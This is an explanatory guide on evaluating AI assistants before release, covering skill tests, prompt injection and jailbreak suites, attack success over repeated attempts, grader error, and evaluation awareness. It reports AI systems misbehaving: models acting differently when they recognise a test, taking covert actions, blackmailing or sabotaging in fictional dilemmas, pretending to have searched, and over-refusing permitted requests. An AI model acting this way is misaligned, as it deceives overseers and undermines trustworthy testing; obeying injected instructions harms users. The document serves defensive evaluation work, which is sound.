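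Skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four of the 54 runs with skills, so chance could explain it. There is some evidence of real harm in the run records, where Li and colleagues found skills that prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure or replaced a method that already worked. Han and colleagues also found that agents that only partly followed a skill did worse than agents with no skill, though a run that goes wrong for an unrelated reason would score badly on both following the skill and doing the task.

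The most exhaustive skills raised pass rates by only 0.7 points, compared with 21.5 for skills of standard length. Long and short skills were tested on different tasks, so the tasks with long skills may have been harder to help with. Still, a team that adds rules to a skill after every complaint should rerun the whole suite, not just the new case.

In the three combinations where Li and colleagues had agents write their own skills, pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written, and sometimes the skill contained errors stated with confidence.

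### Choosing tests by what changed

If the shop grows to 40 skills with 100 cases each, running every suite once takes 4,000 runs. After an edit to one skill's instructions, the shop can run just that skill's 100 cases. A new model requires all 4,000 because it can change how the assistant chooses and follows any skill. A new system prompt also requires all 4,000. For example, the shop's two lines about short answers could make any skill's answers leave out something important.

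This selection is less safe than in ordinary software, where tools can trace which tests run the changed lines and skip the others. The model reads all the skill descriptions before it chooses a skill, so a change to one description can affect the test results for every other skill.

Suppose the returns team finds that its skill loads too rarely and adds "Use this whenever a customer is unhappy with an item" to the description. Agent Skills encourages this, advising authors to "err on the side of being pushy." Results on the returns suite improve, but the customer with the cracked blender now gets instructions for posting it back instead of a refund. Running the refund suite would reveal this error, but nobody does so because the refund skill hasn't changed.

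Forty skills form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs in which one skill could take requests from the other. Testing each pair with 20 requests, three times each, would take 46,800 runs. Running every skill's own 20 invocation requests three times takes 2,400, and each run can stop as soon as the assistant has opened a skill or started work without one. That is affordable whenever a description changes, so the rules become:

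| What changed | What to run |
|---|---|
| One skill's instructions or scripts | That skill's full suite |
| One skill's name or description | That skill's full suite and every skill's invocation tests |
| A skill added or removed | The new skill's suite, if there is one, and every skill's invocation tests |
| The model, system prompt or harness | Every suite |

The negative requests should come from the pairs of skills most likely to be confused, such as returns and refunds. Software can suggest these pairs by comparing the embeddings of the skills' text. NVIDIA runs such a check, according to its *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication*, but an overlap only produces advice, while a serious security finding or a failed live test can block publication. Treating overlap as advice seems right, because similar wording doesn't prove that the model will confuse two skills. The shop has only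 five skills, so it can write requests for all ten pairs.

### How skills interfere with one another

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) measured how similar skill descriptions affect a model's choice of skill. With 20 clearly different skills, the model always chose correctly. Keeping the total at 20 while replacing some skills with pairs that sounded alike but did different things, such as calculating a sum and calculating an average, cut accuracy by 18–30%.

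The number of skills also affects accuracy. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports an experiment in which accuracy was 96–98% with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64 and 64% with 256. Models differ widely in how many skills they can handle. In tests for *SkillCoach* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash began to make worse choices after about 26 extra skills, while another model did so only after about 194. A team that switches models could therefore exceed the new model's limit without adding any skills.

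Unrelated skills can also reduce performance, which tests of similar pairs would miss. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) installed up to 1,000 irrelevant skills beside the relevant ones for 82 SkillsBench tasks. Across three open models, the share of relevant skills opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%. The models opened no skills in about half of all runs, and they rarely opened a wrong skill in place of a relevant one. Han and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in much smaller libraries, where most of the loss came as the library grew from one skill to ten.

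Success rates can hide this. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 37 of the tasks. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the share of relevant skills it opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in three tries fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. A strong model can often work out a programming procedure without the skill, but it has no way to work out the shop's refund limits, so the shop has to check whether the skill loaded as well as whether the answer looked right.

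An invocation test that only shows the model a request and asks which skill it would use can pass a system that fails in use. When Liu and colleagues tested the three open models this way with 1,000 irrelevant skills, the models picked 73.9% of the relevant ones, about the same share as they had opened with no irrelevant skills installed. They could recognise the right skill but failed to open it while working on the task.

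Choosing skills in a separate step in the product can help. With 1,000 irrelevant skills available, GLM-5's success rate rose from 42.7% to 58.5% when a first call to the model picked up to five skills and the agent saw only those. But that call typically took about 19 seconds, a long wait for a customer in a chat window.

Adding a skill can even shorten the other skills' descriptions. According to *Agent Skills*, in OpenAI's Codex documentation, the list of skills may take up only about 2% of the text the model can hold, or 8,000 characters if that size is unknown. If the list is too long, Codex shortens the descriptions, and if there are very many skills, it may leave some out. With 8,000 characters, 40 skills get 200 each, about a fifth of the longest description the format allows. Codex might cut the phrase that made the refund skill load.

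All of these failures depend on which other skills are installed, so the shop should run its invocation tests with the full production set. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most of the evidence for skills comes from experiments that supply the right skill for the task, while a deployed agent has to choose from whatever is installed. The average gain in SkillsBench has this limitation.

### A deleted instruction caught by one check

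Continuous integration means running tests automatically whenever someone proposes a change to shared code. An example from Anthropic applies this to the files that steer Claude Code, including CLAUDE.md (which holds standing instructions), skills, and hooks (scripts that run at set points in the agent's work). The tests run when a proposed change touches any of these files. They also run every night, which can catch a provider's unannounced model updates.

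In this example, an insurer's website shows customers the status of their claims. One line in CLAUDE.md tells Claude not to log the full contents of requests and responses, because they can contain personal data. The test repeats a real past task, which was to add logging so engineers can see which claim a customer asked about and what the system returned. For each run, the test software restores the code as it was before that task, adds the proposed version of the instructions, and gives Claude the task again. It also deletes the test files from Claude's copy so Claude can't read the checks.

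The existing tests must pass, the code must meet the formatting rules, and Claude must not have deleted lines from the old tests. One script then looks for logged fields tagged "personal data", and another looks for a full response in the log.

Suppose someone shortens CLAUDE.md to fit on a page and drops the line about logging, which looks redundant because a skill and a hook already keep tagged fields out of the logs. Claude now logs the whole response. The check for tagged fields passes because none of the response's three fields has a tag, and three other checks pass too. But one field is free text, and in the test claim it contains a customer's name and phone number, so the fifth check fails. The line is restored before the change reaches the shared code.

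An average over the checks would have given this run 80%. Anthropic's example requires every check in every test to pass, but allows a lower threshold for a suite of 20 to 50 tests. A lower threshold would cause fewer false alarms, but a 95% threshold would allow two failures in 50 tests, and the deleted line caused only one.

The team can keep the strict threshold and investigate each failure before blocking the change. It could run the failed test ten times with the old CLAUDE.md and ten times with the new one. If Claude logs the full response in six of the ten runs without the line and none of the ten with it, the line wasn't redundant.

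## Adversarial test suites

An adversarial suite tests how the assistant responds to people who want it to break its rules, such as a customer seeking a refund they aren't owed or a stranger seeking someone else's address. Requests in the golden set and skill tests come mostly from people who want the assistant to do its job, so a candidate can pass all of those tests and still be easier to abuse than the current version.

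### What the suite tests

Some attackers ask the assistant directly for forbidden help. At the shop, they might ask how to claim refunds dishonestly. Others hide an instruction in something the assistant will read during a task, such as an email, a web page or a product review, and hope it will obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The person using the assistant during such an attack may be innocent.

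Attackers may also try to extract private data, sometimes through prompt injection. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. A specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

Finally, an attacker may keep insisting or rephrasing after each refusal, over many turns. These conversations are hard to grade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports test results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model with different safeguards), includes an example. A user kept asking for a list of campaign supporters with invented identities. The model refused each time, but while refusing it described how someone could put such a list together. A grader that looked only for a refusal would have passed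 that conversation.

Grading is easier when an attack aims at an action such as a refund, because code can check the shop's database.

### Success rates and the number of attempts

An attack success rate can be a share of attempts or a share of targets, where a target is something the attacker wants, such as a refund on a particular order. If each attempt has a chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is:

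1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A reported 1% success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts.

The formula assumes that all targets are equally hard. Suppose instead that one target in 100 breaks on every attempt and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts at each target will break only 1% of them. With independent attempts, the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 63%, and an attacker who learns from failures could do better. Measuring the share requires actually making the repeated attempts.

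In Anthropic's results, the share of attempts that succeed can be far lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In one test, an automated attacker tried to inject instructions into coding tasks, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, 2.68% of attempts worked, but at least one worked in 27 of the 40 scenarios (68%). In a similar test in which the assistant operated a computer's screen, attacks on Fable 5.1 worked twice in 2,800 attempts, in two different scenarios, while attacks on Opus 5 worked five times, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore did better than Opus 5 by attempts but worse by scenarios, though with so few successes the difference may be noise.

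The card also reports attack success after 1, 10 and 15 attempts on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The benchmark has 1,804 prompt injection attacks in 37 scenarios.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

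After 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the most robust model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. These figures are from September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models in November.

Other developers have often reported less. VentureBeat noted that the card for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave prompt injection scores without showing how they changed over repeated attempts, and that Google's card for Gemini 3 gave improvements over earlier models but no absolute rates. Both models are now old. OpenAI reports that its current model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If failures were independent and equally likely on every request, an attacker with five attempts would succeed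 36% of the time against Astra and 93% of the time against Sol. Astra would be a large improvement, but its refusal rate on single requests makes it look safer than it would be against repeated attempts.

A gate should therefore test as many attempts as the product allows. The shop can limit how often a customer retries, but that doesn't help against prompt injection. Suppose someone plants an instruction in a popular kettle's reviews, and the assistant reads those reviews in 5,000 conversations a day. Each conversation is another attempt, so an instruction that works 0.1% of the time would succeed about five times a day.

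### When two success rates can be compared

A release gate compares the candidate's success rate with the current version's, and that comparison can be misleading even when both numbers are accurate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They require that the two rates estimate the same kind of quantity and that each be a valid measurement of it.

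Many comparisons fail the first condition because the number of attempts differs. In one well-known paper, a new attack succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%, but the new attack had 392 tries at each request and the older one had a single try. An attack with a 1% chance per try would succeed 98% of the time with 392 tries, so you can't tell from the two rates which attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 plain requests, with no attack added, to Llama 2, an old open model, repeating each one 50 times at a high temperature. The grader judged at least one answer a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, though with a different grader.

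In their experiments, raising the sampling temperature hardly changed an attack's success rate on a single try, which stayed at about 20% over most of the range tested. The chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A gate that ran each attack once would have missed the risk added by changing this setting.

The second condition fails when the test cases or the grader are at fault. Some of the 160 requests labeled harmful were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke the policy it was supposed to break. An assistant that correctly answers such requests gets a bad score.

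Grader errors can create a difference between two versions that are equally safe. The rate that a grader reports is, on average:

reported rate = (share of real breaks it catches × true rate) + (share of safe answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose the true break rate at the shop is 0.5%, and the grader catches 95% of real breaks and wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. The reported rate will be about 1.5%, and two-thirds of the reported breaks will be false. If the candidate's style leads the grader to flag 2% of safe answers instead, the reported rate will rise to about 2.5%, even though the candidate is no less safe.

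This has happened with real models. Claude 2.1 gave safe answers in an unusual way, and two graders often mistook them for harmful ones, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In another study, reported success rates fell as answers got longer, plausibly because the grader's errors depended on length. The shop's candidate gives shorter answers, so the shop should have people check the grader on a sample of answers from each version. When real breaks are rare, a person can also read every answer the grader flags.

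### Fixed suites and attackers who adapt

A fixed suite runs the same known attacks against every candidate. It takes little enough compute to run after each change, and it shows whether the candidate has become more vulnerable to attacks that the current version resists, but not how it would handle attacks that nobody has written yet.

Anthropic warns that fixed test sets can give a false sense of security. It cites Nasr and colleagues, who found in 2025 that stronger, adaptive attacks got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Similarly, in tests of 2026 models, ready-made attacks rarely work, and most successes come from attackers who revise their attempts after a refusal.

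Even an adaptive automated attacker can give a reassuring result if it is weak. Gray Swan trained the attacker in the coding test on the 40 scenarios, practicing against earlier Claude models. It later built a stronger attacker for the same scenarios, with longer training and more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that worked and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

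| Model, with thinking on | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) |

The same Opus 5 model looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5 against the earlier attacker but did slightly worse than Fable 5 against the stronger one. A team that chose between them using the earlier results would have ranked them wrongly for better-equipped attackers.

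The stronger attacker's success rates don't predict what would happen in use. It had practised on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually can't see how a company has set up its assistant, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch. Anthropic's products also have safeguards, including a check for injected instructions in whatever the assistant reads. That check reduced the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, so the protection depends heavily on stopping an attacker before the 200th attempt.

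A fixed suite can also be biased towards the candidate if its attacks were chosen because the current version failed them. Suppose the shop's testers store 50 attacks that work on the current version, and the candidate resists 30 of them. This doesn't show that the candidate is safer overall, because nobody has yet looked for its own weak points. Gray Swan's benchmark has this problem because its attacks come from public competitions, and the models that competitors targeted tend to score worse. For this reason, Anthropic reports results only for models that weren't targets. The shop can avoid the bias by giving testers the same number of hours and attempts on both versions.

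That takes skilled people, so it makes sense to run the fixed suite after every change and bring in testers for larger ones, such as a new model. OpenAI used both offline tests and jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders to conclude that GPT-6 Astra is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. New attacks that testers find can be added to the fixed suite, which needs such additions to stay useful. Anthropic, for example, updated its test conversations about tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with changes in attackers' behaviour.

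### Why small changes need the suite

An adversarial suite is worth running even on the shop's candidate, which differs from the current version by only two lines about short answers, because part of an assistant's protection is in its system prompt. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt for claude.ai, its chat product, improved how Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests, both in single questions and in longer conversations. When Claude Mythos 5 showed weaknesses in some areas of child safety, Anthropic largely dealt with them by updating that prompt.

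If adding text can strengthen an assistant's protection, removing or contradicting that text can weaken it. These results don't show how often an unrelated edit does so, but at the shop, an instruction such as "Leave out details the customer did not ask for" could lead the assistant to skip the question that checks whether a customer owns the order.

Settings that seem to affect only speed can also change how well a model resists attacks, in ways that are hard to predict. Many models can work through a problem before answering, which Anthropic calls thinking, and a team might turn this off to get faster replies. In the computer-screen test, turning it off raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.18% to 3.57%. Against the stronger coding attacker, it raised the rate for Sonnet 5 from 19.47% to 40.30% but slightly lowered the rate for Opus 5.

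Gray Swan once labelled some results "without thinking" when the models had been thinking, because a change to Anthropic's service had turned thinking on for customers who had not explicitly set it. A gate should record every setting that it tests, including those left at their defaults.

A new safeguard can open a gap somewhere else. Fable 5.1 has a filter that looks for requests related to hacking and hands them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger attacker's test, the filter handed over about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That doesn't prove Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others, because the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking. Either way, the harm to a user would be the same, so the shop has to attack the complete configuration,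 including the main model, its filters and any backup model.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a company's own examples. A fine-tuned model should therefore go through the full suite like any other new model, even when the examples are harmless.

### Harmless requests that resemble attacks

To catch over-refusals, the suite also needs harmless requests that closely resemble its attacks, and a refusal of one of them counts as a failure. The shop could pair its cases like this:

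| The assistant must not | The assistant must |
|---|---|
| Advise a customer on claiming a refund dishonestly | Help a customer whose parcel never came although the courier marked it as delivered |
| Obey an instruction that someone planted in a product review | Pass on a reviewer's tip to wash the towels before first use |
| Give a stranger the delivery address for an order | Give a signed-in customer the address on their own order |
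| Grant a refund because a customer has demanded it six times | Grant a refund when the customer finds the missing receipt at the sixth message |

Anthropic tests its models as programming assistants with 61 malicious requests and 61 that are harmless or have legitimate uses, such as checking a website for weaknesses. It runs each request ten times.

| Model | Permitted requests completed | Malicious requests refused |
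|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |

Opus 5 completed the most permitted requests and refused the fewest malicious ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the next model in that line, reports that Opus 5.5 also helped with permitted security tasks most often and refused malicious ones least often among the models tested. But a model can complete more permitted requests without refusing fewer malicious ones. Mythos 5 completed more permitted requests than Sonnet 5, and both refused the same share of malicious ones.

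Small differences in the table may mean little. Mythos 5.1 fell short on about ten of its 610 runs with permitted requests, and Opus 5 on about two. A single request that Mythos 5.1 refused all ten times could account for the whole gap.

How many wrong refusals a company should accept depends on how rare attacks are and how much harm each could do. Suppose 200 of the shop's 100,000 daily conversations are attacks. A stricter prompt that raises the share of attacks refused from 90% to 95% would stop ten more attacks a day. If it also made the assistant refuse another 1% of harmless requests, it would turn away about 1,000 customers a day. That would be a bad trade if each attack cost the shop a few pounds, but perhaps a good one if each exposed a customer's home address. Anthropic accepts some wrong refusals in Fable 5.1's filters for hacking requests because it considers the possible harm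 so serious.

A gate should therefore set a separate limit for each rate, because averaging the two would let a candidate offset new breaks by being more helpful elsewhere. It should also split results by category, as with the golden set. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 improved on requests about biological weapons but got worse on those about surveillance and influence campaigns.

### What it means when no attack succeeds

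Suppose the shop runs 1,000 trials and no attack succeeds. If the true success rate were 0.3%, the chance of that result would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the trials rule out rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In general, if no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n.

If the trials resembled the shop's traffic, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300 bad conversations a day. To bring the limit down to one a day, the shop would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

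The upper limit on the attack success rate is higher when the trials aren't independent. In a test of prompt injection in web browsing, Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and none succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on. Treating these as 1,100 independent trials gives an upper limit of about 0.27%. But if the ten attempts in a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 110 independent trials, which would give a limit of about 2.7%.

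Adversarial cases also don't resemble ordinary traffic, so nobody can predict the number of bad conversations from their success rate alone. Testers write the cases to cause failures, while most customers want to know where their parcel is. If the shop faced 200 attacks a day and 0.3% succeeded, it would expect a break every day or two. Applying the same rate to all its conversations would wrongly predict 300 a day.

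That estimate could be too low, because attackers don't choose their attacks at random from the shop's list. If someone finds one that works every time and posts it online, all 200 attackers may use it the next day. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than with real customers. The 3/n rule limits the estimated failure rate only for the attacks in the suite, under test conditions, so the shop has to estimate separately how many people will attack and how quickly they will find something new.

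### Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

A count of successful attacks doesn't show that some refused attacks came much closer to working than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use those differences to predict failures that haven't happened yet. They estimate how often each query would produce the harmful behaviour if someone repeated it many times. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of producing it on each try, so it would usually look safe in a single trial.

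They then look at how the highest of these chances grows with the number of queries. In mathematical terms, −log(−log p) for the most dangerous queries rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. A simpler way to put it is that if p is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by about the same factor. Here is an invented example in which the factor is 0.75:

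| One query in | Has at least this chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³, or 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about 2% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. They generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the most dangerous among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true chance 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which assumed that the scores followed a standard bell curve, were too low 72% of the time.

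The method also worked on a problem closer to a company's own prompt edits. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then predicted the highest chance, under any prompt, that the model would choose a harmful action in a multiple-choice question, with an average error of about 5 percentage points. Answers to such questions may not reflect what an assistant would do when it can act freely.

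A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, since a forecast of 30 failures a day might mean three or 300. The models were Claude versions that are now obsolete, and the largest forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, although the authors think the method would extend further. The method also assumes that later queries are of the same kind as those in the test. That assumption fails when attackers adapt or customers start using the assistant for something new.

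Forecasting can also be expensive. Most of the experiments used the model's own probabilities for one specific harmful answer, which a company that rents its model may not be able to get. The alternative is to repeat each query. The researchers took at least 100 answers to each query when they did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which would mean at least 100,000 runs for a suite of 1,000 attacks. The shop could save money by running each attack a few times and then repeating only those that seem most likely to work, since the forecast depends on the top ten.

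### Training on the test cases

When a team fixes a successful attack and reruns the suite, the new score may exaggerate how much safer the assistant has become. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The model misbehaved 22% of the time in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail or sabotaging a rival system's work.

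Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas like those in the test, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the test only to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of those reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations.

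A different set of examples, in which the assistant advised people facing their own ethical dilemmas, lowered the test rate just as far with one twenty-eighth of the training text and also improved the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on cases like those in the test because the test stops detecting a problem that is still there.

They make an exception for narrow faults. If a model is vulnerable to one specific jailbreak, they think it sensible to train against it directly. But it is hard to know how narrow a fault is. Suppose the shop's assistant obeys an instruction in a product review, and a developer adds a line to the prompt telling it to ignore such instructions. The failed case now passes, but the assistant may still obey an instruction in an order's delivery notes. The suite won't reveal this if all its cases put the instruction in a review.

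The shop should still add the line, since attackers already know they can hide attacks in reviews. To find out whether the fix works outside reviews, the shop needs to test it with attacks the developer has never seen, hidden in order notes, emails and supplier web pages. If those attacks still succeed as often as before, the developer has fixed only one case of the weakness.

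## Whether the assistant behaves in tests as it does in use

Golden sets, skill tests and adversarial suites all run the candidate on stored inputs, and the shop assumes that customers will get answers of the same quality. That assumption can fail because the tested system differs from the one that serves customers, or because the model detects a test and responds differently.

### How the test environment differs from production

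Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, counts the environment a system runs in as part of its configuration. By that definition, the shop's tests run on a different system from the one its customers use. Each golden-set question starts a new conversation on a lightly loaded server, from a test account with one order, and a simulated order lookup returns a result immediately. A real customer may be on the twentieth message of a chat about one of six orders when the lookup times out.

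Staff who test the candidate may use an internal build with features that customers don't have. Some faults also depend on what happened earlier in a session, as a caching fault in Claude Code did in 2026. Tests that always start a new session can't reveal these faults.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much the environment matters by forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT and comparing the forecasts with real traffic. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

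To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the test environment on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the kind of conversation matched production, so any remaining difference came from the environment. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfectly matched environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software that generated the test answers, which differed from the production software.

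The shop can run the same check before it judges any candidate. It puts the current version through the test set-up on recent conversations and compares the failure rate with that of the answers customers received. If 2% of the test answers fail but 5% of the live ones did, the set-up understates the failure rate, and it will probably understate the candidate's too.

### When a model recognises a test

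Evaluation awareness means that a model can tell it is being tested, or reasons as if it were. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a full conversation transcript and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 writes before it answers for statements that this was a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for "metagaming", reasoning about how someone will score or supervise the answer.

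| Conversations | Copy calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench programming problems | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column shows how easily the tests can be told apart from real use, not whether the model thinks about the difference while it works. The copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real traffic for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The shop's golden set may be harder to recognize than these tests, which the shop can check by mixing 200 golden-set conversations with 200 real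 ones and asking the model to sort them.

Published rates for other models come from different tests, so they aren't comparable with these. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22% for the older Claude Opus 4.1. It also reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found Claude Opus 4.6 so aware of being tested that Apollo couldn't properly assess its alignment. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model's responses often mentioned that it was in a test. The tests were variants of three extreme scenarios, so a model that recognised one variant as a test would probably recognise the rest.

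A model's awareness that it is being tested can also grow during training. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports that the rate of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of a single training run.

### How much recognition changes the results

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests. The size of the effect is harder to establish. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports on two OpenAI models trained not to take covert actions, which are actions a model hides from the people it works for. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the share of runs in which the model mentioned being in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for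 o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini, and the researchers think this increased awareness probably caused part of the improvement.

If both rates describe the same runs, they give a rough upper limit on how much of the fall in covert actions could be due to the models recognising tests. Even if every o3 run that mentioned a test would otherwise have included a covert action, that would explain 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points, or about a third of the fall. For o4-mini, the limit is about two-thirds. The limit doesn't hold if the models often recognised tests without mentioning it.

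According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic tested this more directly by suppressing the internal patterns in Sonnet 4.5 that it had linked to recognising tests. The model then mentioned tests in 0–40% of cases instead of 80%, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 1–9%. Some of that rise could be a side effect of the suppression, but the original 0% rate clearly depended on more than good behaviour towards users.

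Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. In September 2026, Anthropic described a simulated hacking exercise that had no solution within the rules. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the setting was fake. The test may therefore overstate what these models would do to a real company.

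What a model says about its surroundings may be a convenient excuse, so discounting the results because of it would be rash. When Anthropic replayed part of a real incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more often but kept attacking at about the same rate. It stopped only when the evidence that the targets were real was unambiguous.

For a release gate, the danger is that two versions differ in how often they recognise the test. Say that the shop's assistant breaks a rule in 2% of conversations that it takes for real and in 0.2% of those it takes for tests. The rate in the test is then:

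test rate = (share recognised × 0.2%) + (share not recognised × 2%)

Suppose an assistant breaks a rule in 2% of the conversations it classes as real and 0.2% of those it classes as tests. If the current version recognises 80% of tests, it breaks the rule in 0.56% of them. A candidate that recognises 95% breaks it in 0.29%, so the gate records that rule-breaking has almost halved. If both versions mistake 5% of live conversations for tests, both break the rule in about 1.9% of live conversations, and customers see no improvement.

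Igor Ivanov, who builds alignment tests meant to look like production data, argues that it's fine for a model to always suspect a test, as long as it can't tell tests from real use. If the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, the formula gives the same rate for both. The easiest way to get close to this is to test on real conversations.

### Replaying recorded conversations

OpenAI published an early form of this method in December 2025. Williams and colleagues then tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The procedure has five steps:

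1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current version, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate write the next answer in an environment as close to production as possible.
3. Have software search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, freeze it, and count the cases. The resulting rate is the forecast.
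5. After release, run the same graders on live traffic and compare the real rates with the forecasts.

The last step, which teams seldom take, is to test the gate itself. Here, replay's forecasts were compared with those from a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, much like a suite of the shop's past incidents. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least half from one release to the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the older prompts did so in seven. Replay's one error was serious, because it forecast that sexual content would become rarer with GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 answers.

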